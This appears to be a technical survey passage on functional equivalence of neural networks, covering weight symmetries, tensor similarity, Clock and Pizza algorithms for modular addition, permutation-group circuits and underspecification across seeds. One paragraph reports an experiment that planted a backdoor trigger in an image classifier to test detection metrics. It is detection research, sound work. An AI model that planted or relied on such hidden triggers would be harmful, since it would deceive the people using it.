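| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

With the number of inputs fixed at five, the share fell slightly instead of rising as the hidden layers widened. These networks were tiny and untrained, so the percentages are weak evidence about trained models. Reaching the maximum rules out only a continuous range of equivalent weights nearby, so a quite different setting of the weights could still compute the same function.

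Examining layers one at a time also misses some ReLU symmetries. According to *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026), changes within single layers account for all the redundancy in tanh networks, but ReLU networks have symmetries that span at least three layers.

### Same function, opposite activity

Changing the weight between two units that are never active together leaves every activation as it was, so few people would say that it alters the mechanism. The larger of two numbers is a harder case:

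max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) = b + ReLU(a − b).

Each formula describes a network with one ReLU unit and a direct connection from one input to the output. For a = 3 and b = 5, the first network adds 2 to 3, and the second adds 0 to 5. Their outputs are equal for every pair of real numbers, but the hidden unit is active in the first network only when b is larger, and in the second only when a is larger.

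Reordering hidden units cannot turn one of the two networks into the other, because each has only one. Rescaling cannot either, because it would require c = −1, and c must be positive. The networks compute the same function because ReLU(x) = x + ReLU(−x). Flipping the sign of the hidden unit's input reduces its output by x, and the direct connection from input to output adds x back.

The example does not contradict the theorems. Without a direct connection, a network has to pass the value *a* through the hidden layer as ReLU(*a*) − ReLU(−*a*). Phuong and Lampert count such a network as degenerate because its two units respond to multiples of the same quantity. The network also violates Rolnick and Körding's assumption that every boundary is visible in the output, since max(*a*, *b*) does not bend along *a* = 0.

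Whether this is a difference of mechanism or of notation depends on how changing the hidden unit affects the output. Setting it to zero makes the first network output a and the second output b. By contrast, reordering and scaling only change the notation, because setting h1 in network A to any value v, including zero, gives the same output on every input as setting its rescaled copy k2 to 2v.

Translating between the two max networks in the same way gives g = h + a − b, where h is the first network's activation and g is the second's. Setting h to zero corresponds to setting g to a − b, which varies with the input, so no fixed value of g has the same effect. The networks therefore differ in mechanism at the level of units, but the coarser description "take one input and add any amount by which the other exceeds it" fits both. That description is enough for someone who only wants to know whether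 the network compares its inputs, but someone who plans to remove or edit the unit needs the finer one.

### Aligning units before a comparison

Comparing the weights of two trained networks makes sense only after removing differences that don't affect the function. Differences in scaling are easy to remove by dividing each unit's incoming weights and bias by their combined norm and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. For attention, one can compare the product of the query and key matrices, which stays the same under a change of basis.

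Matching the order of the units takes more work. One can measure how similar each unit in the first network is to each unit in the second, by their weights or their activations, and look for the pairing with the highest total similarity. Standard algorithms find it in a number of steps that grows roughly as the cube of the number of units, without trying all of the roughly 10^89 possible orderings of a 64-unit layer. In a deep network, though, the best order for one layer depends on the orders chosen for its neighbours, so repeatedly matching one layer at a time can end in a good match that isn't the best.

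Git Re-Basin (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2023) made this kind of alignment well known. Networks trained from different starting weights usually end far apart, but Grigsby and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that they may be close once their neurons are reordered. Researchers usually check this by measuring the error along the straight line between the two sets of weights. REPAIR, a follow-up method by Jordan and colleagues, also rescales the activations of the networks along this line to keep their error low.

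The error of a network made by averaging two networks' weights doesn't show whether the original two compute the same function. A low error shows only that the averaged network performs well, and the two max networks show that the error can be high even when the originals compute the same function. Both compute the maximum exactly, but averaging their weights cancels the hidden unit's incoming weights to zero, so the averaged network outputs a/2 + b/2, the mean of the inputs.

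### Tensor similarity

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque et al., 2026) avoids matching units by using models whose functions are polynomials. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs instead of applying ReLU, and attention multiplies two sets of scores instead of applying softmax. Two polynomials that agree on every input must have the same coefficients, so we can compare the models' functions by comparing their polynomial coefficients.

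One network has a single hidden unit that computes (a + b)(a − b). Another has two hidden units, a·a and b·b, and subtracts the second from the first. Both compute a² − b², because the first expands to a·a − a·b + b·a − b·b and the middle terms cancel. Tensor similarity cancels these terms and then takes the cosine of the angle between the two networks' lists of coefficients. The result lies between −1 and 1, and for single-layer models it is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. These two networks score 1 although they have different numbers of units and take different steps. The metric therefore measures behavioural equivalence over all inputs, not sameness of mechanism.

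The version used in the experiments weights the coefficients so that the score equals the networks' average agreement on normally distributed inputs. A formula gives that average from the networks' weights, without sampling. The choice of distribution still affects the score. On a toy task with nine kinds of input, the score's correlation with the measured similarity of outputs was above 0.9 for eight kinds but only 0.61 for the ninth. In that case, one of the four input values was always −10, and many weights had no influence on the answer.

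Deep models have too many coefficients to list, so the calculation goes layer by layer, keeping a table of the similarity between each hidden quantity in one model and each in the other. It makes cancellations only within a layer, so it can miss equivalences. Suppose one two-layer model computes (a·b)(a·b) and another computes (a·a)(b·b). Both equal a²b², but a·b has no term in common with a·a or b·b, so the first layers score zero and so do the whole models. A low score between deep models is therefore weaker evidence that they differ than a high score is that they match.

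Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the metric on delayed generalisation, often called grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples long before it gets new ones right. They trained a single-layer model to add two numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113) on 60 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and compared saved copies from throughout training. The copies fell into three groups: initial, memorising and final. After accuracy on the held-out pairs had jumped to 100 per cent and could no longer distinguish the copies, the similarity scores kept changing while the model settled on the frequencies it uses to represent numbers.

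In another test they inserted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They first trained a model to read house numbers from photographs, then trained it further on data in which a tenth of the images had a small black diamond in the corner and the label 9. After this, the trigger worked 96 per cent of the time, while accuracy on clean test images remained at 81 per cent. The table shows how well each measure separated copies of the model saved before the backdoor was inserted from copies saved after. Each value in the table is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

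| What the measure compares | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change without the trigger. It did only modestly better than comparing raw weights until it was focused on the output for 9. An auditor also needs a copy of the model from before the backdoor was added, and cannot tell from a low score what changed.

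The method does not apply directly to standard transformers, because their functions are not polynomials. ReLU is zero for every negative input, whereas a nonzero polynomial in one variable has only finitely many zeros. Softmax is not a polynomial either, because it involves exponentials and division. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues applied the metric to a two-layer language model, but they had to build it with multiplicative attention from the start. They cite evidence that such models can perform about as well as ordinary ones, and concede that developers would have no reason to adopt them at scale without comparable performance.

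## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm?

Modular addition is the most closely studied test of whether separately trained networks learn the same mechanism. The task is to compute (a + b) mod n, the remainder after dividing a + b by n. With n = 59 there are only 3,481 pairs of inputs, so researchers can run a network on all of them. Many trained networks get every pair right, so these networks are behaviourally equivalent on all the task's inputs if only the chosen answer counts. Researchers still disagree about whether they compute their answers in the same way.

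### Numbers on a circle

Each network first converts a number into an embedding, a learned list of coordinates. In many trained networks, pairs of these coordinates place the numbers on circles:

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/n.

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. With n = 12 and k = 1, the numbers are arranged as on a clock face, with consecutive numbers 30° apart. With k = 5, consecutive numbers are 150° apart, and 0 and 5 are next to each other. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies. It scores each possible answer c by adding up the evidence from all of them, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

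### Adding angles and adding arrows

One way to use a circle is to add the two angles, as people do when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. The standard identities for the sum of two angles are:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues found in transformers trained on modular addition, scores each possible answer c by multiplying cos w(a + b) by cos wc and sin w(a + b) by sin wc, then adding the products. The score equals cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The algorithm requires multiplying coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which attention can do.

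The alternative is to treat the two embeddings as arrows from the centre and add the arrows. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this the Pizza algorithm. The identity cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) · cos((x + y)/2), and its counterpart for sines, give:

cos wa + cos wb = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

sin wa + sin wb = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

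The combined arrow therefore lies along a line at half the angle of the sum. On the clock face, 1 + 3 gives an arrow at 60°, half the angle of 4. The sum 8 + 8 also equals 4 modulo 12, but its arrow points the opposite way, at 240°. Both directions represent the same answer, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc, which explains the name.

To read off the answer, the network has to double the angle so that the two ends coincide. ReLU units can do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Using the midpoint of the two embeddings, which is half the combined arrow, the score for c comes to about

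|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. For 3 + 9 on the clock face, the embeddings are (0, 1) and (0, −1). They cancel, so the factor is zero and every answer gets the same score. The embeddings of 2 and 8 also cancel, although the answer there is 10 instead of 0. The Clock still gets 3 + 9 right because it adds the angles, and 90° + 270° is a full turn, which corresponds to 0.

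To handle 3 + 9, the network needs another circle with an even k, because the two numbers are opposite each other whenever k is odd. With k = 2 they both land at 180° and produce the longest possible arrow, but the answers 0 and 6 share a point on that circle, so the ordinary Pizza computation gives them the same score. In a trained network, Zhong and colleagues found a variant, the "accompanying pizza", that can distinguish them. It takes the midpoint on the circle with frequency 2k, reverses it, and compares it with the answers on the circle with frequency k without doubling the angle. With k = 1, the midpoint for 3 + 9 is (−1, 0), so c gets a score of cos(30° · c), which is highest at 0. For 0 + 6 the midpoint is (1, 0), and the score is highest at 6.

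The table gives the score of the correct answer, 0, for four sums. The Clock and Pizza columns use k = 1.

| Sum | Clock | Pizza | Accompanying pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 6 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 + 7 | 1 | 0.87 | −0.50 |
| 4 + 8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 + 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding half the last column to the Pizza column makes all four scores positive, so a network without any Clock can still get every sum right. If n is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. For n = 59, the factor for the pair 0 and 29 is 0.03 at frequency 1 but 0.44 at frequency 17, so a circle with one frequency can compensate where the factor for another is small. The scores usually still vary with a − b, so a Pizza network can match a Clock network on every answer but differ in confidence.

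### The original claim

Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern in two versions of a one-layer transformer, trained with n = 59. One version had fixed attention, which passed on both embeddings in constant proportions, so it could not multiply them. The other had ordinary attention, whose weights depend on the input. The researchers compared the two versions on two measures.

Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to a tiny change in each of the two embeddings. Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the response is the same for both and the measure is close to 100 per cent. In Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. The second measure, distance irrelevance, is the average spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. It is 0 if the score depends only on a − b, and close to 1 if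 a − b makes little difference.

| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

An intervention by Zhong and colleagues supports the measures. When they removed all but one circle from the constant-attention model, its overall accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, with zero accuracy at some values of a − b, as expected if the model uses the Pizza algorithm. The ordinary model's accuracy did not depend on a − b. After the removal, the Pizza formula explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the constant-attention model's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

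Zhong and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions, using an "attention rate" of 0 for constant attention and 1 for ordinary attention. As the rate rose, the trained networks shifted sharply from Pizza to Clock. In wider networks, the shift happened at a higher attention rate. They attribute this to width strengthening the linear layers more than the attention. Some networks appeared to be hybrids, perhaps with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

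Two details limit the claim. Zhong and colleagues identify Pizza by the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) in the scores, whatever circuit produces it, because they prove that any symmetric weighted sum of the two embeddings' coordinates contains that factor. The way real Pizza networks read off the angle is more complicated than the formula above. The two algorithms also leave most networks unexplained. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that met the standard for a circle. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and nobody in this dispute has worked out in detail how those networks add.

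### One algorithm for every architecture?

The first challenge came from McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that Clock and Pizza networks, and plain layered networks without attention, all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that you can identify any whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. Only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10, respectively.

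A prime such as 59 cannot be split up like this, but each frequency still groups some numbers together. On the circle with k = 17, 7 is next to 0, because 7 × 17 = 119, one more than twice 59. A unit tuned to this frequency might be active for the neighbours 52, 0, 7 and 14. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. One group leaves many candidates, but only the correct answer scores well at every frequency.

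Few frequencies are needed. If a network uses m random frequencies, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, when

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For modulus n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough, and eleven are enough for a modulus a thousand times larger. In the experiments, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of n, except in networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which used about n/2. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why adding an embedding or a layer changes this.

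The formula cannot show whether Clock and Pizza differ, because the proof models the scores as a sum of terms cos w(a + b − c). This is the Clock's score, and it lacks the factor that distinguishes Pizza.

Their experiments are more informative. They fitted each first-layer unit's input, before ReLU, with a "simple neuron":

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

Here φ and ψ are constants that can differ from unit to unit. The fit was close in transformers with either kind of attention. Across a wide range of training settings, networks also kept their accuracy when fitted curves replaced the real units. The curves for the later layers of transformers were more complicated. If attention had already added the angles, as Clock requires, the units would receive cos(w(a + b) + φ) instead, which no simple neuron can produce.

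However, high accuracy in a replacement test of this kind does not prove that the original network works the same way as the idealised model. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that ReLU networks trained on modular addition learn input weights closer to square waves than to smooth curves. Idealised models built from the phases of those waves reached 95.8 per cent accuracy, although the networks that supplied the phases reached 0.40 per cent because incorrect training labels had kept them from generalising.

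Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) made the second challenge in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, using one Clock model and one Pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had published. They examined the inputs to all the first-layer units that share a frequency. If a model used the Clock algorithm, these inputs should form a circle, because every pair of numbers with the same sum should land on the same point. If it added arrows instead, they should fill a disc. The inputs filled a disc in both models, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance in each.

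Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded which input pair activated each unit most. In both kinds of transformer, these pairs clustered around a = b, where the two arrows reinforce each other. By one statistical measure, the two transformers' distributions of these pairs were about 0.03 apart, and each was at least 0.17 from that of a plain network that receives the embeddings side by side instead of added together. They conclude that the Clock, though possible in theory, does not occur naturally in these networks.

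This result is good evidence against the original description of the first layer in Clock networks, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of transformer are the same. On gradient symmetricity, the same kind of statistical distance was 0.78 between the two kinds of transformer, not far below the 0.97 between ordinary transformers and plain networks that add the embeddings. The paper still calls the transformers "very close to each other under all metrics". It also reports that some first-layer units in transformers with ordinary attention combine a simple neuron with a term that depends on a + b, which Clock needs. A complete account must explain why Zhong and colleagues' ordinary model, with a single circle left, did equally well at every value of a − b.

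*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a 2025 conference abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, describes the result in a way that is easier to reconcile with these differences. Both kinds of transformer contain both motifs, with Pizza-like units in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and in the scores. On this account, the terms Clock and Pizza describe parts of a network better than types of network.

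Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Other researchers have not settled on one side. In its survey of related work, *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) says that Zhong and colleagues demonstrated that transformers can converge to Clock, Pizza or a mixture, and describes the single-algorithm result as a claim.

### The parallel dispute over permutations

Addition modulo n is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards, known as S5. A network trained on S5 receives two shuffles, a and b, and must identify the single shuffle, ab, that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Two teams trained the same kind of network on this task and reported different algorithms.

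Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate c. (Mathematicians call such a system of matrices a representation, but the word has a different meaning when applied to activations.) The comparison uses the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the Clock is a special case. In their main S5 network, the traces for two systems of matrices explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores, and removing the rest did not worsen the network's performance.

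*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that networks with the same set-up contain units that test where individual cards go. The only matrix multiplication it found was in a simple circuit that tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. Suppose a unit tests whether the combined shuffle moves the card in place 1 to place 5. This happens exactly when the first shuffle sends that card to the place from which the second shuffle fills place 5. The unit assigns the five possible intermediate places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle, and the same values with opposite signs for the other. The two values cancel only if the places match, so any activity in the unit rules that move out. There are 25 such tests for five cards, and together their results identify the combined shuffle.

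The two accounts predict nearly the same scores. The trace of a 5 × 5 matrix that represents a shuffle is the number of cards the shuffle leaves in place. So the trace used to compare ab with c is the number of cards that both shuffles send to the same place. In one of the two systems that Chughtai and colleagues identified, the trace is one lower. A network that multiplies matrices would therefore rank the candidates in the same order as one that counts matching cards, and the close fit between scores and traces is not evidence for one account over the other.

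Interventions could better distinguish the competing explanations. A mismatch can make a unit's input positive or negative, and ReLU discards the negative half of the signal. Stander and colleagues therefore reasoned that replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help the network, and the average loss (a measure of error) fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the matrix multiplication explanation does not predict this improvement. Reversing the sign of the signals from both shuffles left accuracy at 100 per cent, while reversing only one reduced it to zero.

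Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrices described by Chughtai and colleagues only rearrange these vectors. For S5, there are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the matrices shuffle them like five cards. Each unit corresponds to a pair of these vectors and, when active, lowers the score of every shuffle that carries one to the other. This explains why one team saw matrices and the other saw tests on cards. The matrices organise the weights, but the network does not need to multiply them to find the answer.

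Wu and colleagues tested the explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. Their program takes the weights and an explanation, builds an idealised network, and calculates how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised network's. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is still true but too weak to be useful. For 45 per cent of the S5 networks, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent and ran three times faster than checking every input. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. This result is stronger support than a good fit to the scores, but more than half the networks have no guarantee that high.

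### Disagreements about facts and about description

Some of these disputes have answers that do not depend on how an algorithm is defined. One is whether attention in a Clock network delivers the sum of the angles to the first layer or mainly the sum of the arrows, and the evidence favours the arrows. Another is whether a hidden layer multiplies matrices. For S5, the evidence suggests that it does not, except in the trivial odd-or-even case, where each matrix is a single number.

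Whether Clock and Pizza count as one algorithm depends partly on the level of description. Zhong and colleagues use "algorithm" for the computation on a circle. McCracken and colleagues use it for the whole network's strategy. They compare Clock and Pizza circuits to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently, and say that networks can share an algorithm in this sense "despite mechanistic variability". So both papers could be right if the circuits do differ as Zhong and colleagues described.

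Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of universality, the idea that different networks learn the same thing. In the strong form, all networks learn the same features and circuits. In the weak form, they share only the underlying principles. They found evidence for the weak form, because networks with different random seeds learned different systems of matrices. Similarly, networks trained on modular addition can learn different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces this to the random starting weights, which give some frequencies an initial advantage. Two networks can therefore both work by adding vectors without sharing any frequencies.

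A poor choice of coordinates can also make a shared algorithm look like a different one. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to arranging the numbers in the order suited to addition. Modulo 7, every non-zero number is a power of 3, for example 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5. Once the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

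A coarser description can also hide an important difference. Plain networks that receive the two embeddings side by side keep four coordinates per frequency, which form a torus, the surface of a ring. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count them as universal because the torus can be flattened into the disc. On the clock face, however, the torus keeps (3, 9) and (2, 8) apart, while the disc puts both at its centre. The scores of trained networks that used a torus depended far less on a − b than those of networks that used a disc. Predicting which sums a network will have the lowest confidence on therefore requires knowing which shape it uses.

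## Why do models that agree on familiar inputs diverge on new ones?

Some changes to a network's weights don't affect its errors on the training examples but do alter its output on other inputs, so the training data do not determine how large these weight changes should be. This can happen even in a linear model with two weights.

### A linear model with many solutions

The model has weights (w1, w2) and, for an input (x1, x2), outputs w·x = w1·x1 + w2·x2. Suppose we train it on the input (1, 1) with the target 1 and the input (2, 2) with the target 2. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit both examples exactly.

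| Weights | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (2, 2) | Output at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Let the training inputs be the rows of a matrix X, so that Xw lists the outputs of a linear model with weights w. If a vector v is in the null space of X, meaning that Xv = 0, then X(w + v) = Xw + Xv = Xw. The weights w and w + v therefore give identical outputs on all the training inputs, but their outputs on a new input x differ by v·x.

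Here the null space consists of the multiples of (1, −1). Changing the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) adds v = (0.5, −0.5), which changes the output at (3, 1) by 0.5·3 − 0.5·1 = 1. A bigger test set would not reveal the difference if its inputs also had equal coordinates, because v·x is zero for all of them. One training example with unequal coordinates, such as a target for (3, 1), would leave only one solution.

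### Which solution gradient descent selects

Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, each example adds its error times its input to the gradient. Every training input here is a multiple of (1, 1), so every weight update is also a multiple of (1, 1).

Starting from (0, 0), the errors are −1 and −2, and the gradient is −1·(1, 1) − 2·(2, 2) = (−5, −5). Subtracting 0.1 times the gradient gives (0.5, 0.5), which fits both examples, so training stops. Smaller steps would lead to the same point more slowly. The weights can move only along the line w1 = w2, and no other point on that line fits. Of all the solutions, (0.5, 0.5) also has the smallest norm (the length of the weight vector), because every other solution adds a multiple of (1, −1), which is at right angles to (0.5, 0.5) and so makes the vector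 longer.

Gradient descent never changes the part of the starting weights that lies in the null space. The same step leads from (0.5, −0.5) to (1, 0) and from (−0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). If the starting weights depend on the seed, then so does whether the model outputs 1, 2 or 3 at (3, 1), even though every run fits the data perfectly.

Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, also affects which solution training reaches. It shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. The null-space part of the weights shrinks towards zero because no training error restores it, so runs from any starting point end near (0.5, 0.5).

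The rule for updating the weights also affects what a model does on new inputs. Suppose a linear model has two weights, both starting at zero, and the only training example is the input (1, 2) with the target 3. Gradient descent keeps the weights proportional to (1, 2) and ends at (0.6, 1.2). A rule that uses only the sign of each number in the gradient moves both weights equally and reaches (1, 1). Both solutions fit the example, but on the new input (3, 1) they give 3 and 4, respectively.

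### Underspecification

In deep networks too, some changes to the weights leave the training outputs unchanged. Some of these changes are symmetries, which don't affect the output on any input, but a deep network can also fit the same data with weights that are far apart and compute quite different functions.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of its examples is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.4 with D = 5 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. But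 at the peak, about 30 per cent of the population would be infected at once in the first case and about 15 per cent in the second.

Models can also fail on new inputs because the wrong solution scores best on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, in which case the most accurate model for those photographs has to use the marks. Every well-trained copy should then have the same defect, whereas copies trained by an underspecified procedure have different defects.

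The ink marks are a shortcut feature, one that predicts the answer in the training data but not everywhere the model will be used. Underspecification can lead a model to use a shortcut even when doing so doesn't improve its fit to the training data. In the linear example, let x1 be the intended feature and x2 a shortcut that always equals x1 in training. The weights (1, 0) use only the intended feature, (0, 1) use only the shortcut, and (0.5, 0.5) use both.

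### Early experiments with repeated training

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave the best-known demonstration in language models in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model already trained on general text, 100 times, each time training it further to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

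On held-out examples from the same collection, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and any two models gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of them on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from any other sentence that contains all its words. A model using it would wrongly label "The lawyer visited the doctor" as following from "The doctor visited the lawyer". The table gives the models' accuracy on five kinds of sentence pair for which this shortcut fails, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

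| Kind of sentence pair | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

All 100 models failed on passives, which suggests that the data and pretrained weights led every run to the same shortcut there. On the other four kinds, the order of the examples and a few starting weights determined whether a model failed almost completely or had moderate success.

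*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these models, one that used syntax and one that relied on something closer to a list of the words. It cites Juneja and colleagues, who found that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss, meaning regions of low error with higher error between them. The spread in scores therefore seems to reflect different kinds of solution, not just noise around a single one.

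D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar experiment on image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, from different seeds. They also fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times from a single pretrained copy. The stress tests included distorted ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. Standard deviations across copies, in percentage points, are in brackets.

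| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Accuracy on pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Accuracy on images with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Disagreement on ImageNet, classes shared with ObjectNet | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| Disagreement on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

Two copies of ResNet-50 disagree on half of the ObjectNet images, although their accuracies are nearly equal. Much of this disagreement could come from images that are hard for every copy, so it does not by itself prove that the copies work differently. D'Amour and colleagues therefore tested whether accuracy varied more between copies than it would if errors were random. It did on ObjectNet, but not on ImageNet. Some copies were consistently better at the new images, and they could not be identified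 from their scores on the standard test.

### Do scale and pretraining narrow the spread?

BiT is larger than ResNet-50 and was trained on far more images, and its copies disagree about half as often. But all 30 copies came from the same pretrained network, so the experiment doesn't measure variation from pretraining, which can matter. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The models' scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending partly on the pretraining seed.

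Language models pretrained from different seeds tend to reach similar average accuracy but often choose different answers to individual questions. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model whose loss spiked during training. Agreement between seeds on which multiple-choice answer was chosen, whether right or wrong, was only moderate, with a κ of about 0.5. This agreement peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then fell.

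Results from somewhat larger models are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds for 1.3-billion-weight models trained on 100 billion tokens. They remained substantial when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights varied. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average score on a set of tasks varied by only 0.5 points across three seeds. Scores on a grammar test in the same experiment varied by 1.6 points, enough to change whether the training method under study seemed to help or harm.

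Larger models can even vary more between training runs than smaller ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for a smaller and a larger version of BERT. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Some of this variation is chance, because equally good models score differently on a finite test. Excluding it, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08 points. The tests used familiar kinds of input, and the paper treats the larger model's spread as a sign of unstable fine-tuning, so the result does not show that larger models differ more on new inputs.

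Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation for why scale has no single effect on how much runs differ. They trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. The smallest models all failed, so their results varied little. Above a certain size, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded, and more runs succeeded as the models grew further. On this account, increasing scale first makes runs differ more and later makes them differ less, at a model size that depends on the task.

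Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights 80 times and trained the resulting models further on a mixture containing 10 per cent exam questions. Some runs of the model with 0.5 billion weights answered in the required format, while others scored near zero. Every run of the model with 1.5 billion weights scored at about the level of guessing or better. The runs shared most of their pretrained weights, so they only partly substitute for independent pretraining.

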